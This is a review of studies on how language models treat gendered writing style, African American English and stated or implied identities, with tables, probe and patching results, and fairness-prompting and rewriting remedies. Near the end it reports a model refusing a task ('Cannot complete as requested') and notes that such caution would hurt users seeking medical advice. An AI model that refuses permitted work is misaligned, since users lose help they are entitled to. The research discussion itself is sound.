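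The comparison is more likely to show an effect from style than from a name, because a name is only a word or two and softening changes most of the request. The measures also can't detect the sort of difference a name might make. For example, a model could stress teamwork in a woman's cover letter and leadership in a man's while using sentences of the same length. Van Koevering and Field cite earlier work in which model-written recommendation letters described people with men's names as having more leadership potential.

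*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) offers some independent support for the idea that subtle cues can matter more than explicit ones. Swapping gendered words significantly changed the feedback from all six models tested, while explicit gender cues changed it consistently in only three. The researchers measured how much the feedback changed, so the result doesn't show who got better advice.

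The effect of style in the table is also small. Softening the request made job applications about 3.6 points more readable and lowered their reading level by a little under half a school grade. All of them stayed at about a first-year college level, and a busy recruiter might well prefer the plainer letter.

In their one test of how the documents come across, Van Koevering and Field showed GPT-4 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters and asked which writer seemed more competent. Of 105 pairs, it chose the writer of the direct version in 25 and the writer of the softened version in 11, called 67 a tie, and gave unusable answers for two. It chose the direct writer as more powerful in 39 pairs and the softened writer in 34. The difference on competence is probably more than chance, but it comes from a single run in which a model judged its own writing and no human employer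 read the letters. The researchers treat it as preliminary.

### Whether the models were copying the request

A model that matched the user's writing style would produce plainer documents for people who write plainer requests, even if it associated nothing with gender. The researchers ran two tests of this explanation on GPT-4.

In one test, the researchers predicted a feature of each response, such as readability, from the same feature of the request. The request's readability accounted for 25% of the variation in readability among job applications (R² = 0.25) and 8% among emails. The highest figure for any complexity measure was 34%. They take these results as evidence that the model copying the request's style can't explain the effect.

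But style also explains only a small share of the variation. Suppose readability scores for job applications have a standard deviation of 15 points. A difference of 3.6 points between two equally large groups then accounts for about 1.4% of the variation, far less than the 25% that the request's readability accounts for. If the softened requests were easier to read than the direct ones, copying the request's readability could easily produce the whole difference. Putting the request's style and readability into the same regression would test this. According to the abstract, the effects persist after controlling for prompt complexity, but each regression in the methods section has only one predictor.

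The other test is more informative. GPT-4's emails contained an average of 1.5 hedges after softened requests and 1.0 after direct ones, so some of the injected features carried over. Mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, showed that these features explained part of the difference in plainness on a few measures and left much of it unexplained. This counts against the idea that the prose was plainer because GPT-4 copied hedges, tag questions, adjectives and collective words, but a model can pick up a casual tone without repeating any of them.

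### Inside a small Llama model

Van Koevering and Field then looked for the two cues in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, on 1,034 pairs of prompts with sign-off names. At layer 5, a probe distinguished softened prompts from direct ones with 98.8% accuracy. The probe for the name's gender was most accurate at the same layer, reaching 71.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

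The first figure is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 had filled the softened prompts with "maybe" and "don't you think", so a program that counted those words would also do well. Since the study began with 427 requests, some of the 1,034 pairs may also be near-copies of each other with different names, and a probe scores higher when it has trained on a near-copy of a test item. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt, which dilutes the effect of a single name much more than that of a style that runs through the whole text.

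Probes show that information is present, but a model may not use it. Activation patching tests for use. The researchers ran the model on a softened prompt, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the matching direct prompt, and measured how far the model's prediction of the next token moved. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

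KL = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

The measure is zero when the two predictions are identical. Its average was 6.4 to 6.6 when the researchers patched any of the first eight layers, and it fell to 5.4 by layer 22. The researchers conclude that the early layers contribute most to changing the response based on style.

An early layer, however, still holds little more than the words of the prompt, so patching all of it effectively swaps one prompt for the other. The largest shift came from layer 0, where the model has not yet processed the words and the probes did no better than guessing. The divergence of 6.5 is also very large, since with natural logarithms it means that tokens likely under one prediction were typically several hundred times less likely under the other. This suggests that patching may have scrambled the text, because the two prompts in a pair seldom have the same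 length or word order. Comparing two differently worded prompts in the same style would have shown how much of the shift was due to style.

The LessWrong post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* describes a narrower patching experiment on the same Llama model. The experiment edited one feature of a message at a time and patched only the tokens that both versions shared. For emojis and stated identities, the information stayed near the edited words in the early layers and had moved into the rest of the message by about layer 16. The early layers may matter in Van Koevering and Field's test mainly because the information is still near the edited words in those layers.

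### Style as a stand-in for gender

The more ambitious claim in *It's How You Ask* is that models may treat a softened style as a sign that the user is a woman and respond with a stereotype. The abstract supports this by placing names and style in "the same representational space", but the body describes them as largely orthogonal. This means the directions for the two cues are nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the other.

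If the model inferred from hedges that the user is a woman, the style and name directions would probably overlap. Both probes did best at layer 5, but this is weak evidence of overlap because many properties of a text's wording are easy to read from the early layers. The evidence that the directions are orthogonal is also indirect. It is mainly that the style probe worked about equally well with women's names (97.8%) and men's names (97.6%). Training a probe on names and testing it on style would have been a direct test of overlap.

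*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) comes closer to such a test. The researchers located directions for gender, race and class using conversations in which users stated them, then linked those directions to indirect cues. The LessWrong author used other researchers' probes for the user's gender. In 520 pairs of messages, adding one emoji had the largest effect on the gender estimate and flipped it in 15% of the relevant pairs, always from male to female. Three other small models showed a similar pattern. The estimates were crude, since the probability that the user was a man came out at 94% for a neutral question and 97% for "My husband and I".

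In one demonstration, adding an emoji to a request for advice on staying calm during turbulence changed the user's estimated gender from male to female, and the reply included more about anxiety. Pushing the activations back toward "male" while keeping the emoji removed the extra reassurance. This fits the chain from style to inferred gender to response that Van Koevering and Field propose, but it is only one example, and it involves an emoji rather than a hedge.

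Pushing activations in this way is called steering, and Van Koevering and Field tried it for writing style at layer 5. They tested two strengths in each direction:

| Strength | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
| −30 (more direct) | Repeated "I", "We" and "Our" |
| −15 (more direct) | Broken formatting and stray place names |
| 0 | Ordinary letter |
| +15 (more softened) | More hedges and uncertainty |
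| +30 (more softened) | Repeated "you" |

The researchers conclude that the style is entangled with features the model needs to write coherently. Only pushing the model toward more hedging produced usable text, while a remedy for plainer documents would presumably need the opposite push. Pushes with a strength below 15 might have worked better. The test also changed the model's own writing rather than its response to a user who hedges, so it provides little evidence about whether other edits to a model's activations could remove the effect.

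### How differently women and men write

If a model responds differently to a writing style, the size of the resulting gender gap depends on how much more often women use that style than men. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of face-to-face conversation with 3,502 participants. Women used more tentative language overall, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups) of 0.23. The difference was smaller for hedges (d = 0.15). For tentative language overall, it was larger in research laboratories (d = 0.28) than elsewhere (d = 0.09).

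If hedging follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen woman hedges more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time. It also means that if 34% of men write heavily softened requests, about 40% of women do. Softening made GPT-4's job applications 3.6 points more readable, so the average gap between women's and men's applications would be

(0.40 − 0.34) × 3.6 ≈ 0.2 points

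Nobody would notice a gap of that size in a letter. The calculation is only a rough guide because it uses a figure from speech and treats style as either fully present or absent. Women who write heavily softened requests would get the full effect, and Van Koevering and Field acknowledge that men who write that way would too.

Tentativeness also depends on the topic and the recipient. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* describes an experiment in which Nicholas Palomares asked nearly 300 students to write emails on assigned topics. Women wrote more tentatively than men about changing a tire, especially to a man, and men wrote more tentatively than women about makeup, especially to a woman. He found no difference on neutral topics such as recommending a restaurant.

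The best evidence on requests to chatbots comes from programming. For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected 746 prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women hedged more, mostly with modal verbs such as "can", and wrote "can you" more often, though both groups preferred indirect requests. A classifier trained to predict gender from the prompts was only 60% accurate on people left out of its training data. The probe's 98.8% therefore measures how thoroughly GPT-4 rewrote the requests and is weak evidence of how easily a model could identify a woman from requests she wrote herself.

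In a second study by Janzen and colleagues, men and women used chatbots to solve the same programming tasks, and their code passed tests at similar rates. When the researchers had other models review the code, the models approved 70.6% of the women's submissions and 62.9% of the men's. In a third study, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Prompts with words associated with women, such as those stressing clarity and collaboration, produced longer code that was easier to maintain. The feminine style was arguably an advantage here, although a prompt that stresses clarity is also a request for clearer code.

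### Gendered style in newer models

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families. It placed simulated conversations before benchmark questions and, as a proxy for gender, gave some users an assertive style and others a softened ("mitigated") one. For some features, including style, some models gave wrong answers to more than 17% of the health questions they had answered correctly without the conversation. But the study didn't separate the results for the two styles, so the losses may have been just as large for assertive users. The losses could also come from having any earlier conversation.

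In the same study, more readable answers tended to be more accurate on mathematics and less accurate on health questions, which is another reason not to treat plain prose as a sign of either good or poor service.

Hedging seems to hurt writers more clearly when a model evaluates them. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models marked down hedged answers in simulated job interviews even though the content was equally good. An interviewer might reasonably count it against a candidate that they sound less sure, but the result suggests a more serious risk than receiving a slightly plainer email.

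Follow-up tests in the LessWrong post gave GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 two versions of a request for a book recommendation. The models were more likely to recommend romance novels in response to a chatty version with an emoji, and science fiction and thrillers in response to a blunt one. When asked afterwards about the chatty user, they consistently guessed that the user was a woman, and sometimes cited the emoji or the writing style. Their travel advice focused more on safety and wellness for feminine-seeming users, and more on adventure and nightlife for masculine-seeming users.

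Names had little effect in these tests. A request signed with a woman's name got the same advice as one signed with a man's, while a request that said "I am a woman" got advice tailored to women. Identity also affected salary and medical advice much less than advice about books and holidays. The author guesses that the models learned in post-training when they may act on an inference about the user.

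These were small, informal tests, and an emoji might suggest a light-hearted book to anyone. But they show that current models can connect a writing style with a gender, which Van Koevering and Field's experiment left uncertain. None involved work documents. A cover letter could fall on either side of the author's proposed line, because employment is an area where discrimination is obvious, but tone is a matter of taste.

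### Whether users can avoid the effect

Van Koevering and Field's case against relying on self-presentation runs as follows:

1. Women use hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and collective words more than men do.
2. Models respond to these features with simpler, less formal documents.
3. Such documents could make the people who send them seem less competent.
4. The features are largely unconscious and part of a culture, so people can't easily stop using them.
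5. Users therefore can't easily avoid the effect, and developers should address it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about habit, which the experiment didn't test. No participants wrote requests or tried to change them. The researchers support the claim by citing a book about language and identity at an American high school, but talking to classmates differs from typing a request, which a user can reread before sending.

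People already adjust their style when they type to a chatbot. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people reserve softening strategies for other humans. Both findings suggest that people can modify their style, though neither shows that a particular user could drop every hedge on request.

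The best evidence that changing a request's style changes the result is the experiment itself, in which GPT-4 rewrote the requests and the documents came out differently. A user who deleted "maybe" and "don't you think?" would be making much the same change. This is also easier than the task in *Beyond PII*, where most participants failed to hide a personal attribute. Hedges are a short list of visible words, and the user doesn't have to conceal a gender.

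Van Koevering and Field accept that users could rephrase their prompts or have a model do it for them, but they object to the cost of the extra tokens, which would be "effectively putting a price on women-associated linguistic features". Most users also don't know that the effect exists. For some people, a blunter style would feel unnatural or be out of place at work. Hedges can also carry meaning. Someone who writes "I think the meeting is on Tuesday" may be unsure, and if the hedge is removed, the model may state the wrong day as fact.

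Habit, effort and fairness are good reasons not to make users responsible for the problem, but a user who knows about the effect may still be able to avoid it.

The researchers would prefer developers to train models to write for the document's reader instead of responding to the style of the request. Users could then phrase their requests however they liked, even if they had never heard of the problem. Users who hedge can already ask for something similar by adding that the letter is for a hiring manager and should be formal. Van Koevering and Field did not test whether adding this would cancel the effect of the hedges.

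## Instructing the model to ignore dialect and identity

Asking for a formal letter corrects one result for one user. A more general remedy is to tell the model not to let the writer's dialect or identity affect its answer. It needs no access to the model's training or activations, so anyone who can write a prompt can try it. Researchers have tested four main forms:

- A plain instruction states the rule, as in "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation."
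- An assigned role describes a fair judge, as in "You are an unbiased linguistic analyst".
- Step-by-step reasoning has the model work through a decision before giving it, for instance by asking whether a job suggestion rests on what the person said or on how they said it.
- Review adds further passes. One model suggests that the writer is a janitor, a second objects that nothing in the text supports this, and a third rewrites the answer. The same model can play all three parts.

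### Early success with stated identities

Instructions worked well in an early test at Anthropic. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Claude 2.0 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. The prompts stated the person's age, race and gender, or gave an age and a name that suggested the other two. The researchers compared each group with a White man of 60:

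discrimination score = log odds of "yes" for the group − log odds of "yes" for the White man

The log odds are log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of "yes". A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%. Without any instruction, Claude favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavored people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were larger when the prompt stated them than when only a name suggested them.

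One of the most effective instructions told Claude that it had received the full profile because of "a technical quirk in our system" and that using protected characteristics was illegal. It asked Claude to imagine the profile without them and base its decision on that. The average score fell to about 0.15, enough to move a 50% chance to about 54%. Claude's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with those it made without the instruction, so it hadn't started giving everyone the same answer.

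This was an easy case because a stated race is only a word or two, which the model can identify and respond as if they were absent. A message in AAE has no such word to ignore, because removing the dialect would mean rewriting the message.

### Identities the model has to infer

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested whether instructions also work when the prompt only implies an identity. They gave 11 models short stories about two people, followed by a question such as which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. Some versions called the two a grandfather and a grandson. Others called them Person A and Person B and mentioned that one had wrinkles and the other had smooth skin. The cues covered age, gender, region, religion, class and caste. In the ambiguous stories, the only correct answer was "Unknown", and the bias score was

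bias = (share of answers other than "Unknown") × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that guesses 60% of the time and follows the stereotype in 75% of its guesses scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. These are average scores for the eight open-weight models:

| Prompt | Identity stated | Identity implied |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness instruction | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 0.03 | 0.13 |
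| Five worked examples | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Prompting removed a larger share of the bias when identities were implied, but the bias was far larger to begin with, and more bias remained afterwards.

The improvement may overstate what a fairness instruction can do. The original prompt for implied identities instructed the models to answer from "the provided background characteristics and context", which encouraged them to use cues such as wrinkles. The fairness instruction was to rely only on the context and to answer "Unknown" if it was insufficient, which supplied the correct answer to every ambiguous question.

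The effect also varied widely between models. The fairness instruction reduced implied bias by 90% in Qwen3-32B but by only 38% in Llama 3.1 8B, and step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it in Phi-4-mini. Caste bias was the hardest to reduce. Even with worked examples, its average score was 0.23, compared with about 0.09 for age and 0.04 or less for the other traits.

Three commercial models did better without any fairness instruction. On implied identities, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. Only Claude was more biased when the identity was implied than when it was stated. Vedula and colleagues didn't test dialect, and they dropped race because their human annotators didn't agree on any of the cues for it.

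### Questions asked in AAE

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions that a language model had translated into AAE. All seven were less accurate on the AAE versions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in the social sciences and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. Its explanations for the AAE versions also used simpler language, although the prompt asked for SAE explanations in both cases.

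The researchers then tried five prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most asked the model to acknowledge dialect rather than ignore it. One told the model to treat all dialects as "equally valid forms of expression", and another asked it to act as a teacher experienced with linguistically diverse students. A fifth combined elements of the other four.

| Prompt | GPT-4, SAE | GPT-4, AAE | GPT-4 gap | GPT-3.5 gap |
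|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| Clear, readable answers | 82.3% | 72.4% | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| Experienced teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Recognize dialects | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Combined | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The combined prompt narrowed the gap by more than half in both models, mostly by making answers to AAE questions more accurate. It also cut the difference in reading ease between GPT-4's explanations from 8.0 points to 2.5.

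Some of the remaining gap may come from the translations. In one computing question, "It cannot return a value" became "It can never return no value", and a procedure that "cannot call" others became one that "can't holler at" them. When the researchers had GPT-4 translate a sample of questions back into SAE, about 6% had changed in meaning. These errors would lower accuracy even in a model that treated both dialects alike, and no instruction about dialect can restore information lost in translation.

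### Judgments about people who write in AAE

An exam question has a right answer that can pull the model back on course. A judgment about someone's character leaves more room for stereotypes. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave three models 15 pairs of sentences in SAE and AAE. The models had to choose adjectives for the writer, decide whether to trust them, pick a job for them and do five similar tasks. Another language model then scored each answer for bias from 1 (least) to 10. The gap is the average score for answers about AAE writers minus the average for SAE writers:

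| Model | No instruction | Role | Step-by-step | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The role prompt cut Claude's gap by two thirds but didn't reduce the gap in the other two models. Llama's gap rose from 1.19 to 1.47, which could easily be chance. The standard error of that change is roughly 0.4, given the reported spread and 120 scores per average.

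The scores are a weak measure. Ullasci and colleagues don't name the judge model, and they leave human evaluation to future work. They acknowledge that the judge may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect. The judge also rated how biased each answer was, not whether the two dialects were treated the same, so a model that called every writer lazy could have a gap of zero.

The models' actual choices are easier to interpret. With the role prompt, Claude stopped calling AAE writers "lazy", "dirty" or "stupid", and it picked software engineer over janitor for six of the 15, up from one. The role prompt didn't change the difference in trust between the dialects. Claude distrusted 11 SAE writers and 12 AAE writers without it, and 13 and 14 with it. Llama trusted 11 SAE writers and seven AAE writers without step-by-step reasoning, and 14 and two with it. The reasoning therefore widened the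 gap from four writers to 12, and this result doesn't depend on the judge.

Review produced the smallest gap in every model. But the critic was meant to find unsupported or stereotyped statements, presumably much of what the judge was looking for, so the reviser may have been removing the wording that the judge penalized. The test was also tiny, and some of the pairs hardly differed. In one, both versions contained "ain't" and the only change was "doing" to "doin".

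### Two writers side by side

Employers and moderators often compare texts instead of judging them one at a time. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and saw both tweets in a pair together in the other.

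The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, this time using the standard deviation of the differences between paired ratings. They count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated tweets alone, the gap on articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three, in favor of SAE, and the gap on determination was below 0.2. Seeing the tweets together widened most gaps. DeepSeek's grew by 52% on average, and the number of traits on which its gap exceeded 0.5 rose from eight to 11. These are some of the average ratings from the paired condition:

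| Trait | Llama, SAE / AAE | GPT-4 model, SAE / AAE | DeepSeek, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

Pairing didn't consistently widen the gaps in two other versions of Llama. The comparison for Llama 3.1 is also uneven, because the model refused to rate about 40% of the tweets when they appeared alone but only 11% when they appeared in pairs.

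Kondapally and colleagues then tested a remedy only on Llama 3.1. They added two sentences to the prompt, stating that different dialects can express the same meaning and telling the model not to let dialect influence its evaluation. The paper is inconsistent about the result. According to the main text, the instruction reduced bias in paired ratings and on several traits in single ratings, but the chart captions describe small, mixed changes, with pairing still widening the gap on several traits.

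The instruction didn't reliably remove the bias. Small improvements in this model are also hard to trust, because it gave the same rating in all five runs for at most 27% of tweets, depending on the trait and dialect. Training Llama to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the SAE version had mixed results too. An employer might get a smaller gap by having the model rate each application separately, though separate ratings also favored SAE.

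### Why an instruction can fail

Fairness instructions have also failed in some tests on admissions and hiring. One possible reason is that the model doesn't detect what is influencing it, and so has little chance of correcting for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) identified 30 factors that affected at least one model's decisions in tasks such as hiring and lending without appearing in its written reasoning, though this omission doesn't prove that the model can't detect them. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models did, sometimes only to call them irrelevant.

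When a user writes in dialect, an instruction to ignore race may also target the wrong influence. Tonneau and colleagues found that answers can depend on a request's reading level as well as the race the model infers, so the instruction would presumably leave part of the effect in place.

A model may also overcorrect. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) had three small open models recommend jobs or news based on a person's history. The prompt called the person "this user" or implied a gender or age with words such as "her" or "a senior citizen". The researchers compared how much each word changed the recommendations. Asking Llama to reflect on possible biases cut the gap between age groups in job recommendations from 0.504 to 0.139. In Gemma, however, all three fairness instructions widened the gap between genders, from 0.061 to at least 0.167. In one case,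 the recommendations made under a fairness instruction were mainly news about women.

Vedula and colleagues also report overcorrection, but their evidence is doubtful. When a story stated where people came from and made the right answer clear, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias score of −0.50, meaning only a quarter of its answers fit the stereotype. If the stereotyped answer was right half the time, the model must have got at least a quarter of these questions wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its average accuracy of 97% across the six traits. More likely, the stereotyped answer was right less than half the time.

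Finally, a model may refuse the task. When Ullasci and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to choose adjectives for a writer, it sometimes answered "Cannot complete as requested" when using step-by-step reasoning. Refusing to judge someone's character from one sentence is sensible, and it probably helped lower Claude's bias scores, but the same caution would hurt a user who wanted medical advice.

### Who can give the instruction

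Chatbot users can add an instruction to a message or save it in their settings. Rotar and colleagues designed their prompts for ordinary users. But an AAE speaker who writes "ignore my dialect" draws attention to it. In the paired ratings, labeling the tweets as SAE and AAE widened the gap in DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model. None of these experiments tested prompts in which users describe their own dialect and ask the model to ignore it.

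A deployer (a company that builds a product on a model) can put the instruction in the system prompt, where it applies to everyone. A deployer can also add a review step, which requires extra model calls for every answer. When a model screens job applications, only the employer or its supplier can do either, because applicants don't control the prompt.

Deployers also have the data to test an instruction by running matched requests in both dialects through their own product. They would need to repeat the test whenever they changed models, since the role prompt that helped Claude Haiku had no effect on Llama 3.2.

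## Rewriting the request before the model answers

Rewriting the request removes dialect and identity before the model reads it, while an instruction to ignore them leaves them in the prompt, where they can still affect the answer. Users can do the rewriting themselves by using Standard American English and leaving out who they are, or a company can put software between the user and the model to do it for them.

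### How speakers adapt, and what it costs them

The best evidence on users comes from research on voice assistants. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African Americans keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they had changed how they spoke to get better results. Having to do so bothered 20 participants and frustrated 16. One objected, "I have to change how I speak and who I am".

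These numbers don't show how common adaptation is, because the researchers recruited only people who already believed that their way of speaking caused errors. Even in this group, people differed about the reason. Fifteen agreed that they had to adapt because the technology doesn't understand people of their race, and nine disagreed.

In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022), 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas asked a Google Home speaker health questions. Many had code-switched for decades, changing how they spoke to suit the people they were with, and they found it tiring to do with a machine. Some gave up on a question and asked something else, and one wanted to write her questions down first, which defeats the purpose of a voice assistant.

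Some of this effort was unrelated to dialect. One woman asked "how do I find if I'm diabetic" and got the information she wanted only after changing the question to "what do I do if I'm diabetic". Neither version is in AAE. She was guessing which phrasing would work, as speakers of any dialect might have to.

Typing removes the problem of accent, but it may make it harder for users to notice when they need to change their wording. A voice assistant often fails visibly, by apologizing or calling the wrong person. When a chatbot gives a speaker of African American English a slightly worse answer, nothing shows that different wording would have produced a better one.

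### Which features cost accuracy

How much a user would have to change depends on which features of a dialect cause the trouble. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules to SAE text, to convert questions from three tests into six other varieties of English. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ covers science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects. The program changed only the questions, not the answer options. These are the percentages of correct answers for SAE and AAE:

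| Model | BoolQ, SAE / AAE | SciQ, SAE / AAE | MMLU, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.3 / 67.8 | 94.3 / 93.3 | 34.1 / 34.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4 / 82.7 | 96.6 / 96.1 | 61.3 / 59.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.7 / 85.9 | 97.7 / 97.0 | 71.5 / 69.7 |

The abstract's reported losses of up to 20% cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in SAE. Gemma lost about 15% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in AAE, but its overall accuracy rose slightly. It was close to guessing on MMLU, so rewording the questions turned some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

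The researchers then applied the grammatical rules one at a time. They singled out three that lowered accuracy and that occur in more than one dialect:

| Feature | Example | Questions it could apply to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" in place of "there" | "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" | 1,629 | −3.1 points |
| "Y'all" in place of "you" | "What should y'all use to protect your eyes from chemicals?" | 1,377 | −1.3 points |
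| No "is" or "are" before a noun | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | 5,911 | −1.0 points |

On questions where one of these features could appear, and which the model had answered correctly in SAE, that feature alone accounted for 64 to 85% of the loss in AAE, Appalachian English and Southern English. An AAE speaker might conclude that three small edits would solve most of the problem. But at least 70% of the questions had no place for any of the three. Across all 32,667 questions, their combined effect is roughly

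(1,629 × 3.1 + 1,377 × 1.3 + 5,911 × 1.0) / 32,667 ≈ 0.4 points

The average loss for AAE across all questions and models was about 1.4 points, so a user who made only these edits would recover a little over a quarter of it. This estimate is rough, partly because the effects of features can compound. On questions that could take three common features of Singaporean English, the losses from each feature alone added up to 1.2 points, but the loss from all three together was 2.0.

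The program's output also differs somewhat from what people write. It puts "y'all", a plural, in questions addressed to one person or to nobody in particular, such as "can y'all drive with a beer in texas". Pan and colleagues cite other work in which AAE written by people lowered accuracy more than this program's version did, so the loss of accuracy for people who write in AAE may be larger and may come from other features.

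### Who should have to adapt

Even a few edits are unfair if only some people have to make them. An AAE speaker would have to learn which features matter and check every message for them, and might feel they were hiding part of themselves. Many already adjust their language like this at work. Harrington and colleagues argue that voice assistants should adapt to their users, and that demanding code-switching excludes people who have long had to fit other people's standards.

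Adaptation can also hide the fault from developers. If AAE speakers always switch to SAE when they use a chatbot, its developers see few requests in AAE and have less reason to improve how the model handles them.

Users should still have this information. Someone with an urgent medical question can't wait for a better model, and many AAE speakers are very good at changing their style. Harrington and colleagues describe that experience as a strength that designers could learn from. A company that publishes advice on wording helps its users, but it should still give them a product that works without that advice.

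### Software that translates the dialect

Software could rewrite the request for the user. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, playing a dialect expert, translates the user's question into Standard American English. The model then answers the translated question as a privacy expert, using an extract from a company's privacy policy. The dialect expert checks the answer against the original question and can send it back for revision.

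On one of two tests, where a perfect score is 1, GPT-4o mini originally scored 0.394 on questions in SAE and 0.344 on the same questions in rural AAE. With the system, it scored 0.601 and 0.588, so the gap fell from 0.050 to 0.013. Most of the improvement can't have come from translation, because the SAE questions needed none and still improved by 0.207. The expert role and the extra check probably raised scores in both dialects.

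Averaged over all the dialects, answers based on the translation alone scored 0.53, and the dialect expert's check raised this to 0.59. The expert overrode 23% of the first answers. Of these changes, 63% corrected an error and 24% introduced one, so the check turned about one in 18 of the first answers from right to wrong.

The system also needs a description of the user's dialect. Without it, the score for first answers fell from 0.577 to 0.521, but the score after checking fell only from 0.597 to 0.589. A wrong or missing label may do little harm if the result is checked. The system didn't shrink the gap between dialects for every model. When a version of DeepSeek-R1 also received worked examples, the system increased the largest gap from 0.064 to 0.073.

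The questions again came from Multi-VALUE, so the translator only had to undo a fixed set of grammatical changes. Dialect vocabulary can be harder to translate. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) gave image generators prompts in which one dialect word replaced an SAE word, such as "A man driving his whip", where "whip" is AAE for a car, and measured how much worse the image matched the intended scene. When OpenAI's DALL-E 3 rewrote short prompts before drawing, the loss fell from 42% to 27% for Chicano English and from 26% to 13% for Singaporean English. For AAE it rose from 19% to 22%, so a rewriter can help speakers of most dialects and still make results worse for one group.

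### Removing identities that don't matter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, designed a rewriter for stated identities instead of dialect. It has three stages:

1. **Detection.** A small model marks words that describe an identity, such as an age, race, religion or job. A language model then judges whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer. If it is unsure, it keeps the word.
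2. **Neutral answer.** The language model deletes the identities it judged irrelevant and leaves the rest of the request alone. The chatbot answers this version.
3. **Presentation.** In an optional last stage, the model adjusts the style of the answer to suit the user's identity. A check compares the meaning before and after, and if it has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

In one of the researchers' examples, a high school student asks which European countries use the euro. The rewriter deletes the words about high school, and the chatbot lists the countries. The last stage might then put the list in simpler language.

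The rewrite has to keep any identity that the answer depends on, because deleting it would make the answer worse. Suppose a user writes, "I am a Black man. Could the US military draft apply to me?" The detector marks "Black" and "man", and the rewritten request is "I am a man. Could the US military draft apply to me?" "Black" can be deleted because the draft doesn't depend on race, but the draft applies only to men, so without "man" the chatbot could only say that it depends.

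The rewriter sometimes removes relevant details or keeps irrelevant ones. It removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. It kept "I am a full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to, presumably because both concern work. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewrites and approved 98.8%.

### Four benchmarks and 18 identities

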